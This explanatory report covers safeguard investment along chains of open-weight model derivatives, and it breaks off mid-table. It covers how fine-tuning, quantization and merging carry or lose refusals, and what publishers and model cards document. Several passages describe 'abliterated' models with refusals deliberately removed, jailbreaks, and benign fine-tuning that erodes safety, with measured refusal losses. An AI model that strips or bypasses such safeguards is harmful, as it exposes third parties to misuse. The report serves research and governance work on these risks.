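# Safeguard investment along chains of open-weight model derivatives

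## Open-weight models, their derivatives and the safeguards they carry

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its publisher, the organisation that trains and first releases it, often has little involvement in what others do with it. Other people, called downstream developers, retrain the model for a new task, compress it to fit on a laptop, merge it with another model or build a product on it. Many of them put the result online, where others develop it further. The models they make from the original's parameters are its derivatives.

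Publishers commonly spend money on safeguards, meaning any measure that lowers the chance of harm. They may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, test it, or document its limits. Open questions in AI governance include whether downstream developers invest less in safeguards, why they might, and who is responsible for the result. These questions are difficult partly because a derivative inherits some of its parent's safeguards automatically and loses others without anyone deciding to remove them.

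### What a publisher releases

A language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes as the parameters that define how the model behaves. Setting the weights through training is very expensive, but afterwards anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. With a closed model, the company keeps the file on its own machines, and users send their questions there over the internet.

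A publisher can release a model's weights without disclosing how it was trained. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. A downstream developer therefore usually cannot check what the publisher left out of the training data, and cannot rebuild the model with a better selection.

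A publisher cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, in the same way because other people have their own copies.

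### How people make derivatives

*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sorts derivatives into four kinds, including fine-tuned models, adapters and quantized models. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller dataset. An adapter adds a small trainable module and leaves the original weights frozen. Training one takes much less computation, and the resulting file works only with the parent model. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) examines a quantized copy of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model that takes up 4.4 gigabytes, compared with roughly 15 for a model of that size at ordinary precision.

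Merging, the remaining kind, involves no further training at all. Someone takes two or more models and does arithmetic on their weights. In one common method, task arithmetic, the merged weights are

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B)

where B stands for the weights of a shared ancestor, W₁ and W₂ for those of two fine-tunes of it, and each λ for how much of that fine-tune's changes goes into the mix.

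A real chain can pass through several of these steps. Alibaba published a model called Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned it to follow instructions, and released the result as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A Hugging Face user named bartowski quantized the Instruct version and uploaded it in GGUF, a file format for programs that run models on ordinary computers. Nvidia combined the Instruct version with an image-reading model from Google to make Eagle2.5-8B. Suppose a small software firm downloads bartowski's file and puts it inside an application that drafts replies to patients' emails. The patients are at the end of a chain that runs through Alibaba, bartowski (a volunteer) and the firm, which may never have been in contact with the other two.

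### The shape of real chains

Most of what anyone knows about these chains comes from Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models for download. The Associated Press reported in *Nvidia to spend $13 billion on Hugging Face* (2026) that Nvidia had agreed to buy the platform for $12.93 billion, and that Nvidia's chief executive said it has more than 18 million users. Each model on the platform can have a model card, a document that describes its training, uses, tests and limits. Uploaders can name the parent model in the "base_model" field of the metadata at the top of the card, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*. The platform then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy, unless the uploader specifies it.

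Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used this field to draw family trees of models. They used the Hugging Face API to collect the metadata of all 1.86 million models on the hub at the time, then fetched the model cards individually, about 1.25 million of them. They drew an arrow from parent to child wherever a model's metadata listed a parent. A family is a set of models connected by these arrows.

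One example is the family made up of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and its 146 derivatives. The original had eighteen children, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, and one of them accounted for far more of the later growth than the other. By the time of the snapshot, the family had reached five generations.

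Five generations is more than usual. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 parent-and-child pairs linked by fine-tuning, 40,922 runs of three generations and 10,965 runs of four. Each fine-tune in their trees has at most one parent, so roughly one in five had a recorded grandparent and about one in seventeen had a recorded great-grandparent. Some branches were nearly 40 generations deep. Typically, a popular model has many direct children, most of which have no children of their own, and a few long lines of descent.

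These trees contain only the relationships that uploaders declared. The parent field is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier mapping project that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the hub's models. Some of those models are originals, but others are undeclared derivatives, so the true chains are longer and more numerous than the recorded ones, though nobody has established by how much.

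Newer counts are larger but show much the same pattern. Wei and colleagues collected 2,556,240 model records on 3 February 2026 and found a usable parent for 750,495 of them, about 29%. Their network contained 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tunes, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges, along with 61,386 base models from which the rest descend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) that the hub had passed three million public models by the end of November 2026, and that Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 170,000 derivatives.

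Very few of these models have many users. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026) reports, citing Hugging Face's survey of summer 2026, that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. The number of derivatives is therefore a poor guide to how many people a missing safeguard could reach, since one popular model without it can affect more people than thousands of models that nobody runs.

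Some of the most popular files come from intermediaries in the middle of the chain. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 2.2 billion downloads, describes a new layer of intermediaries between publishers and end users who quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that repackages models for a desktop application, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%. DeepSeek and Qwen, which train their own models, had 9.6% and 4.6%. The chains also cross borders. According to 华尔街见闻, most open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, including fine-tunes and quantized copies.

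### Which safeguards travel with the weights

Whether a derivative inherits a safeguard depends mainly on where the safeguard is. Some safeguards are built into the weights, so every copy of the weights includes their effects. One is safety training, in which the publisher trains the model on examples of refusing dangerous requests. Another is data filtering, in which the publisher removes hazardous material from the data before training, so that the model never learns it.

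Casper and colleagues interpret the research so far as showing that filtering a whole scientific domain out of the training data, such as the biology relevant to weapons, gives durable protection. They cite one filtering method that needed less than 1% of the computing power of the training run. Filtering is much less effective at shaping tendencies such as toxicity or a readiness to refuse, and one team found that a version of it did not work on gpt-oss. Even durable protection only makes safeguards slower and more expensive to remove. Casper and colleagues write that a determined person can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data.

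The method used to make a derivative also matters. Quantization changes each weight only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir compared samples of weights from the quantized Mistral model and its parent and found a similarity of 0.998, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. This is good reason to expect the quantized model to behave like its parent, although the comparison did not test behaviour. Fine-tuning can change the weights on which refusals depend, even when the developer does not intend it. When models are merged, the arithmetic does not favour the safer parent.

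Other safeguards run on the publisher's servers and do not come with a downloaded model. A company that runs a closed model can screen requests and answers with separate filters, check who its customers are, watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. A publisher can release a filter alongside its model, which Casper and colleagues consider valuable, but whoever runs the model has to install the filter and pay for the computing it uses, and can switch it off. A downstream developer who spends nothing on these safeguards therefore has none of them.

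Test results and documentation can be passed on with a model's derivatives, but they may not be accurate for them. Hugging Face asks that a model card cover intended uses, limitations and evaluation results. Once someone fine-tunes the model, the publisher's results describe a different set of weights, and only new tests can show whether they still hold. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss the damage done by benign fine-tuning, so even a developer who runs some tests may see nothing wrong. Many developers also document little. The model cards of derivatives are on average about half as long as those of their parent models. Terms of use can also be lost, since they reach the next user only if each person in the chain passes them on.

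### Spending, safety and the social optimum

People who worry about derivatives tend to conflate three claims: that downstream developers spend less on safeguards than publishers do, that their models are less safe, and that these developers spend less than would be best for everyone. Any of these can be true while the others are false, mainly because derivatives inherit safeguards from the models they are built on.

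An example with invented figures shows how a developer's spending on safeguards can differ from the safeguards its model carries. A publisher spends $2 million on safety training and testing, after which its model gives dangerous help on 2 of 100 test requests. One developer compresses the model for laptops, changes nothing else and spends nothing on safeguards. Another fine-tunes it on customer-service transcripts, which unintentionally raises the figure to 12. After noticing the increase, that developer spends $20,000 on tests and corrective training.

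| | Spent on safeguards | Dangerous answers per 100 test requests |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | $2,000,000 | 2 |
| Developer who compresses | $0 | 2 |
| Developer who fine-tunes and repairs | $20,000 | 5 |

Both developers spent less on safeguards than the publisher, but only the one who spent something ships a less safe model. A survey of budgets would have wrongly picked out the other developer, who compressed the model and spent nothing. That developer never checked whether the compressed model was safe. With a different compression method the figure might have been 9, and nobody would have noticed.

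Whether either of them spends too little depends on how much harm more spending would prevent. If another $10,000 of testing on the compressed model would prevent $3,000 of expected harm, then zero was the right amount to spend, and repeating the publisher's work would have been wasteful. But suppose another $10,000 on the fine-tuned model would prevent $50,000 of expected harm, of which only $4,000 would have fallen on the developer through lost customers or legal claims. A developer that counts only its own losses won't spend the $10,000, which leaves society as a whole $40,000 worse off than if it had.

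Let s be what a developer spends on safeguards, H(s) the expected harm at that level of spending, and α the share of the harm that the developer bears. A purely self-interested developer chooses s to minimise s + αH(s), while the best choice for society minimises s + H(s). In the example α is 0.08, so the developer stops spending once another dollar prevents less than $12.50 of harm, whereas society would want it to continue until another dollar prevents less than $1 of harm. Neither threshold depends on the publisher's budget, so a developer could outspend the publisher and still spend too little, or spend a thousandth as much and reach the optimum.

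Whether a downstream developer has spent "less" on safeguards than the original publisher also depends on the measure. A fine-tuning job may cost a few hundred dollars and a large publisher's training run many millions, so the developer will almost always have spent less in dollars, and that comparison is not very informative. The share of a project's budget spent on safeguards is a fairer measure, but it makes the developer who compressed the model look negligent even though, on these figures, the inherited protection was enough.

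### Accidents and misuse

How much comes back to the developer, the α above, depends heavily on the kind of harm. Accident risk is the risk that a model harms its users or third parties without anyone intending it, as when a model that drafts replies to patients invents a dosage. Misuse risk is the risk that someone uses a model to do harm on purpose.

Accidents often harm the developer's own customers, who complain, leave and sometimes sue. This gives the developer a selfish reason to prevent accidents, at least those it can foresee and that customers can trace to the product. It has less reason to prevent harm to third parties. When a customer misuses a model, he gets what he wanted, and the victim is a stranger who may never learn which model was involved. Safeguards against misuse can also reduce the developer's sales, because they block some requests from harmless users, who find the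 refusals irritating.

Some developers make derivatives specifically to offer models without safeguards. In late October 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page included three models with "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. "Abliterated" means that someone has deliberately removed a model's tendency to refuse requests. Two of the three had download counts of 2.18 million and 1.73 million. Most people who want such a model are presumably not planning a crime, but Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Because the makers of these derivatives put work into removing safeguards, the argument that developers underinvest in safeguards to save money does not explain what they do.

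One developer's effort also affects the two risks differently. A firm that tests its email assistant properly makes its own patients safer, whatever other firms do. Its spending to make the same assistant hard to misuse may prevent very little, because a person with bad intentions can download another derivative of the same parent, or the parent itself.

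## What publishers and downstream developers are known to invest

A direct measure of safeguard investment would add up the money, staff time and computing power that each developer in a chain devotes to safeguards. Developers mostly publish prose instead, in technical reports from the large publishers and model cards from nearly everyone else. These documents are a fair guide to what some publishers did before a release, but a much weaker guide to what downstream developers invested, since many of those developers have little reason to write anything down.

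### Putting a price on a publisher's safeguards

Publishers give few figures. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit how much data a publisher filtered for safety and how much computing power the filtering took. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger of the two models took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. A data filter that used 1% of that time, about the upper limit for the low-compute method mentioned earlier, would need 21,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, it would cost $42,000, compared with $4.2 million for the training run. The $42,000 excludes the salaries of the people who design the filter and check what it removes, which could easily exceed the bill for chips.

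Even with full accounts, it would be hard to say how much a safeguard cost for any one model. OpenAI removed hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, from the training data of gpt-oss by reusing filters from GPT-4o. It had already paid for those filters while building that closed model, so an accountant could assign the expense to either model.

Downstream developers can't invest in filtering a model's original training data, because the model has already been trained when they get it. A firm that fine-tunes gpt-oss on customer-service transcripts, for example, spends nothing on this filtering because it never had the opportunity.

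### What OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss

Among well-known open-weight releases, gpt-oss has unusually detailed documentation of pre-release testing. OpenAI trained the models to refuse a wide range of harmful requests and to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. It then assessed the larger model under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for severe risks that covers biological and chemical capability, cyber capability and AI self-improvement. The model as released fell below OpenAI's "High" threshold in all three areas.

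The assessment might have stopped there for a closed model, but anyone can continue training an open-weight model, so the released version may not be the most dangerous one that people end up using. To test what an attacker could do, OpenAI fine-tuned unreleased internal versions of gpt-oss-120b to be more capable in biology and chemistry or in hacking. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even these versions did not reach High. Outside experts commented on the method, and OpenAI lists which recommendations it followed and which it did not.

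This is stronger evidence than a test of the released model alone, because OpenAI used its own training software, which most attackers don't have. But OpenAI was still judging its own product against its own threshold. The result also depends on how well the testers fine-tuned the model, and someone with better methods or data might later get further.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It decided that it would not, because on most of the tests at least one unmodified existing open model came close to the deliberately modified gpt-oss-120b. That argument is reasonable for a single release, but each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every publisher compares its model only with what is already available, small steps could add up to a large increase in risk that no publisher assessed as a whole.

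OpenAI also writes in the card that, in some contexts, developers and enterprises "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections around the models it runs on its own servers. It calls the document a model card rather than a system card because many different people will build and maintain the systems that use gpt-oss and decide how to keep them safe.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's when the two conflict. To tell them apart, the model relies on labels that mark who wrote each message. The developer's software has to supply these labels, which is easy to overlook. A developer who pastes everything into one unlabelled block of text has no good reason to expect the protection to work, even though the weights are unchanged. OpenAI evidently expected downstream developers to do this work, but the model card contains no evidence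 on whether they do.

### How far publishers differ

OpenAI is not typical. Casper and colleagues studied the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released general-purpose models in 2025. They read the technical report for each organisation's most downloaded model as of 15 October, looking for five kinds of safeguard that matter specifically for open weights: selecting training data for safety, training the model to resist tampering, testing tampered versions, releasing the model in stages, and providing methods for tracing where a model came from.

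Only the selection of training data came up often. Six of the ten reports covered it, at very different lengths:

| Account of safety-focused data selection | Models |
|---|---|
| Dedicated section | Granite-3.3 (IBM) |
| One paragraph | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron-Nano (Nvidia), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) |
| None | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek), GLM-4.5 (Z.AI), EXAONE-Deep (LG), Llada-8B (GSAI-ML) |

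The reviewers found tests of tampered versions for only one model, gpt-oss, which OpenAI covered in a separate paper. None of the ten reports covered the other three safeguards. The reviewers also read reports on image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes, and these contained even less about safeguards. Black Forest Labs and Alibaba each wrote a few sentences about safety-focused data selection, while Stability AI, Tencent and Lightricks did not mention it.

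All five American companies in the table described some selection of data for safety, and only one of the five Asian organisations did. These counts do not show which publishers put in more effort. Casper and colleagues warn that publishers may have used safeguards they did not mention, and they left ordinary safety training and standard testing out of the comparison because developers of closed models use these too. A publisher could have spent heavily on teaching its model to refuse and still appear in the bottom row. DeepSeek-R1 was made by further training an earlier DeepSeek model, so there was less reason to describe the original data in its report. The table also leaves out the separate filter models that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released, which developers can run alongside a main model.

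The ten include no European company. In a mid-2025 account, Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral, Europe's best-known publisher of open language models, had published only a framework for moderating inputs, without further testing of capabilities. They also cite a report that Mistral had committed to the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta, a larger company, published no assessment against its own safety framework when it released its most advanced open-weight series that year, though the framework did not commit it to publishing one.

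These comparisons date from 2025, and publishers have since replaced many of the models in them. Z.AI, which is in the bottom row for GLM-4.5, later co-wrote guidance for the whole field with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies which procedures in an existing set of risk procedures assume that the developer can still restrict access, monitor use or withdraw the model. It concludes that a publisher of open weights should become concerned about a dangerous capability at a lower level than a closed-model company would, because later controls cannot make up for a mistake.

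The framework is advice and does not establish what Z.AI tests before releasing its own models. But it shows that at least one large Chinese publisher now accepts in writing that it loses most of its influence over a model by releasing it. Tse and colleagues write that release moves the capacity for oversight and mitigation to the people downstream. A publisher's fix for a flaw reaches users only if downstream developers adopt it.

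In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek says its model sets a new record among open models on cybersecurity tasks, and lists the result alongside scores for programming and for working as an agent. The company thus presents as a selling point a capability that OpenAI had treated as a hazard to measure before release. The record score is not evidence that DeepSeek skipped such an assessment, and defenders also benefit from capable models.

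These differences make it hard to generalize that downstream developers invest less than publishers. The maker of gpt-oss tested hostile modifications of the model, but a developer who builds on a model with no published safety work might exceed the publisher's documented effort with an afternoon of testing. Casper and colleagues add that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models, so publishers' spending may be too low to serve as a standard.

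### Documentation down the family tree

Model cards are the main record of what the thousands of developers further along the chain invest. Laufer and colleagues compared the cards of parent and child models in family trees built from Hugging Face data. The children's cards were about half as long as their parents', a drop of some 5,000 characters on average. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

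Across the platform, 67% of models had a card. The average card was about 436 words long and the median about 238, because a few very long cards raised the average. Models that belonged to a family almost always had a card, even if it was only a few characters long, while models with no recorded relatives lacked one far more often. Derivatives are therefore more likely to have some documentation than isolated models are, though it is thinner than their parents' documentation.

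Laufer and colleagues interpret the trend as a decline in the effort put into documentation. The automatic wording partly supports this interpretation. It appeared in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not in those of merges or quantized models, which suggests that fine-tuning software generates it. Accepting this default text takes less effort than writing a card, though it may leave readers better informed than a blank page would.

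A card can also get shorter for reasons other than neglect. A parent model may support dozens of languages and many tasks, while its derivatives typically list one language or a handful, so there is less to describe. Someone who quantizes a model and changes nothing else can link to the original card, since repeating its 10,000 characters would not make anyone safer.

Documentation is thinning across models in general, not just derivatives. Longpre and colleagues found that, for original models and derivatives together, the share of downloads going to models whose training data was disclosed and available fell from about 79% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. What looks like downstream neglect may partly reflect a wider change in what people who release models expect of each other.

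### How many cards have a safety note

Length is a crude measure, since a long card may contain only benchmark scores. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026), of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, looked at what the cards contain. They surveyed derivatives of several popular parent models to find fine-tuned models for an experiment on repairing safety.

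The study collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four models with one to two billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. A keyword search of the model cards for terms about fine-tuning and safety, such as "lora", "alignment" and "refusal", left 1,298 cards. The study then used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to classify, yes or no, whether each card documented the task, the training method, the dataset, and any safety-related intent or measures. The same procedure was repeated for two larger parent models.

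| Parent model | Derivatives | Cards left after keyword search | Dataset documented | Safety documented | Safety, as share of all derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,253 | 521 | 148 | 60 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 562 | 388 | 112 | 41 | 7.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 324 | 230 | 47 | 36 | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 549 | 159 | 55 | 10 | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 2,322 | 815 | 324 | 9.7% |
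| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 114 | 57 | 12 | 9.1% |

Across the derivatives of the four small parents, 147 cards documented safety, or 11% of the cards that passed the keyword search and 5.5% of all the derivatives. Far more cards documented what the model was for (1,067) and how it was trained (1,060).

The 5.5% could be too low, because the keyword search may have discarded cards that discussed safety in other words or other languages. It could also be too high, because the language model was asked about safety-related intent of any sort, which arguably includes removing safeguards. Han and Takahashi picked nineteen derivatives made by other people for closer study and recorded a safety note for eleven. Five of those eleven were designed to refuse less, including one with a note that it removes the default refusals. The nineteen were chosen for variety, so the proportion should not be applied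 to all 147, but some of the cards in the count probably describe removing safeguards.

### From documents to effort

If 5.5% of derivatives have a safety note, it is tempting to conclude that about 5.5% of developers did any work on safety. That would be right only if everyone who did such work wrote about it and nobody else had a note. Let e be the share of developers who did some safety work, d the share of those developers who documented it, and f the share of the remaining developers whose cards have a safety note anyway. The share of cards with a note is then

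ed + (1 − e)f

If f is taken to be zero for simplicity, and half of the developers who work on safety document it, the 5.5% implies that 11% of developers did such work. If only one in ten documents it, the figure is 55%. The model cards cannot show whether almost all developers ignore safety or most do something about it, because they contain no information about d.

Model cards alone can understate what a publisher has invested in safety. Han and Takahashi recorded no safety note for the official release of Qwen3-1.7B by Alibaba, one of the world's largest model publishers. Yet Alibaba's technical report on the Qwen3 family describes safety-focused data selection in a few sentences, and the company also released a companion filter called Qwen3Guard.

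Safety notes are not a good guide to test results either. One adapter's card documented training on an Nvidia content-safety dataset, but the adapter scored 14 points worse than its parent on safety tests, while another derivative with no safety note scored 6 points better. Han and Takahashi call safety notes "a poor prior" (a bad basis for a first guess) and advise organisations to test a model before deciding whether to use it.

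What can be inferred from an empty card also depends on who uploaded it. By Longpre and colleagues' count, models uploaded by individual users with no declared affiliation accounted for 38.7% of downloads in 2025, up from 16.5% in the period up to 2022, while companies' share fell from 69.2% to 37.0%. These figures include publishers' own models, so they do not give the split among derivatives.

When a hobbyist leaves a model card empty, it is probably close to an accurate record of their safeguard work. Someone who spends a weekend and $50 fine-tuning a model to write like a favourite novelist has no test team whose work could go unreported. The resulting model most likely has only the safeguards that survived from its parent. That may be acceptable if a dozen people download it, but it matters more for groups that convert models into convenient formats. Longpre and colleagues found that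 three such groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together received over 22% of recent downloads.

A company's empty card is much harder to interpret. A firm may have tested its model thoroughly and see no benefit in telling competitors how, or it may worry that a published list of known failures will be used against it in court. Practice can also vary within one organisation. Two of the nineteen derivatives come from accounts named argilla and argilla-warehouse, and both are versions of the same small Llama model, fine-tuned to call software functions. One has documented safety measures and the other has no safety note. The firm may have treated the two projects differently or just written one card with more care.

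Some downstream developers build derivatives specifically for safety. Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B into a filter that other developers can use to screen content, and a group at the University of Maryland built a similar model, DynaGuard, on Qwen3-1.7B. Both developers invested in safeguards that can benefit other people's models. These investments are exceptions to the general worry about derivatives, but a simple comparison of parent models with their derivatives would miss them.

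Organisations in regulated fields are the least visible. A hospital or bank that adapts a model for internal use has no reason to upload it, so neither the model nor its testing appears in any count of model cards. Any records the law requires would go to an auditor or regulator.

The gpt-oss card reports OpenAI's tests of both models on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations. On a subset of especially difficult ones, the larger model scored 30.0 and the smaller one 10.8 at their highest reasoning setting. The smaller model runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a firm that wants to keep patients' emails on its own computers would likely choose it. OpenAI warns that neither model replaces a medical professional and that it does not intend them for diagnosis or treatment. A firm that uses one to draft replies to patients would have to test for itself whether the drafts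 are safe, and that could cost far more than the fine-tuning. A survey of Hugging Face cannot show whether such firms pay for this testing.

### Whose job developers think it is

Interviews can reveal what developers believe they ought to be doing, which documents cannot. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. They asked about questions that responsible AI guidelines expect engineers to consider, such as how a system might cause harm. The engineers often felt that these questions were outside their responsibility, or that they lacked the power or skills to deal with them. They thought some of the work belonged to whoever came before or after them in the supply chain.

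Widder and Nafus attribute this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from separate components that each do one job. An engineer can use a component without understanding how it works inside, and can hand over a new one without knowing where it will be used. This saves much effort, but it also makes it natural to see harm as a property of the finished product, and therefore as the concern of whoever finishes it.

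Twenty-seven interviews are too few to establish how common the attitude is, and the participants were AI engineers in general rather than people who publish derivatives of open-weight models. Statements about responsibility also do not reliably show how much people invest in safeguards. An engineer may disclaim responsibility for harm and still test carefully because customers insist on it.

Even so, the attitude is hard to reconcile with how publishers now describe the division of labour. OpenAI expects developers to add the filters and monitoring that it cannot supply with the weights. A developer who fine-tunes gpt-oss and uploads the result can likewise expect the firm that builds an application with it to add them. That firm may see a well-known publisher's name at the top of the chain and assume that someone has already dealt with safety. If each party sincerely relied on another to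 provide the safeguards, the application would have no filter.

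## How fine-tuning weakens inherited safeguards, and what repair costs

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, even if every example in the new data is harmless. A developer who spends nothing on safeguards may therefore produce a model that is less safe than its parent. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely degraded a model's safety. Software that screens training data for toxic material does not help, because these examples contain none.

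### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning rewards a model only for reproducing the answers in the new dataset. Suppose a firm trains a model on 10,000 customer-service transcripts. For each transcript, the training software measures the probability the model assigned to the real reply, then adjusts the weights to raise it. Customers rarely ask for dangerous information, so the data contains no refusals, and training doesn't penalize the model if it stops refusing. The weights that produce refusals also help produce ordinary answers, so training changes them too.

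Let θ be the weights, L(θ) the model's error on the new data, and R(θ) the probability that it refuses a dangerous request. One small training step changes the weights by −η∇L, where η is the size of the step, and so changes the probability of refusal by roughly

ΔR ≈ −η ∇R · ∇L

The developer chose the data to reduce L, and nothing in the procedure controls the sign of the product on the right. R falls if training for better customer service also moves the weights away from refusing, but if it moves them the other way, the derivative becomes safer than its parent without anyone having paid for the improvement. R is more likely to fall when the publisher's safety training has already brought it close to its maximum, because most large changes to the weights from that point lower it.

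Researchers disagree about how the weights encode refusals. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one account, in which safety depends on a small part of the space of possible weight changes and broad training overwrites that part. It also cites work that found no clean separation between safety and ability. Measurements by Han and Takahashi complicate the first account. In the small public derivatives they examined, fine-tuning had moved the weights mostly at right angles to the direction associated with refusal. Sushi-Coder, a Qwen derivative for competitive programming, had almost the same refusal direction as its parent (a similarity of 0.97, where 1 means identical) but scored 13 points lower on safety.

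The evidence is better on which data does the damage. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on Dolly and Alpaca, two public collections of everyday questions and answers, using versions without safety-related questions. They then had a Llama model answer the same questions and trained it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose far less, and with the Dolly questions the model became slightly safer after one pass through the data. The training procedure was the same in both cases, so most of the damage came from the unfamiliar content or format of the answers. This is a problem for downstream developers, who usually fine-tune a model to change how it answers.

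### How much safety models lose in controlled experiments

Seth and colleagues work at Lexsi Labs, which sells commercial licences for the repair software their paper describes. They fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, for one pass each, and measured how often the models refused harmful requests across seven benchmarks. Fifteen of the sixteen resulting models refused less often than their parents. The changes below are in percentage points.

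| Parent model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Training on code lowered the smaller Llama's refusal rate by 64.5 points and Qwen's by 0.3, so a developer could not have predicted the loss from the type of data alone. Each figure comes from a single training run, which makes the small differences unreliable, although losses of 30 or 60 points are hard to explain as noise. The results may also be biased, since a company that sells repairs benefits from showing damage.

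The choice of fine-tuning method also matters. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods that train only a small number of parameters. LoRA and IA3 add small trainable components inside the model. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning leave the model unchanged and learn a string of numbers that is placed before every user's message. The researchers used these methods to fine-tune Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models with seven or eight billion parameters on popular conversational datasets. They tested 235 variants on eleven categories of hazard and nine dimensions of fairness, then added 96 variants trained on code.

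LoRA and IA3 were generally safer, while the two prompt-based methods more often reduced safety. Prompt-based methods leave the original weights unchanged, so a model can lose some of its safety without any change to those weights. Llama was comparatively stable, Qwen improved slightly, Gemma declined most and Mistral varied most. Mistral's publisher had not documented any safety training for its model, so its derivatives had less safety training to inherit. Safety also declined in particular categories, including child abuse, in ways that average scores did not show.

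Most adapters already use LoRA, one of the safer fine-tuning methods. Taraghi and colleagues retrieved the configuration files of 49,982 adapters on Hugging Face and found that 48,007 (96%) used it. But LoRA does not prevent large safety losses, since Seth and colleagues also used it in the experiments in the table above. The two studies also disagree about the effect of the task. Taraghi and colleagues found no significant difference in safety between matched models trained on conversation and on code.

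### How public derivatives score

Han and Takahashi tested models that other people had already published, which is closer to what users download. Their main panel consists of the official instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B and twelve of their relatives. From 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, they used about 60% of the prompts to build a repair and the rest to score the models.

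Each model received four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. "Safety" measures how often the model avoids helping with harmful requests, and "cyber" measures how often it avoids helping with hacking. "Harmless requests" measures how often it answers questions that sound alarming but are harmless, and "general" measures knowledge and reasoning. The figures below are differences, in points, from the official instruction-trained version.

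| Model | Purpose or type | Safety | Cyber | Harmless requests | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Before instruction training | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, with safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | Code | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
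| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | Refusals deliberately removed | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
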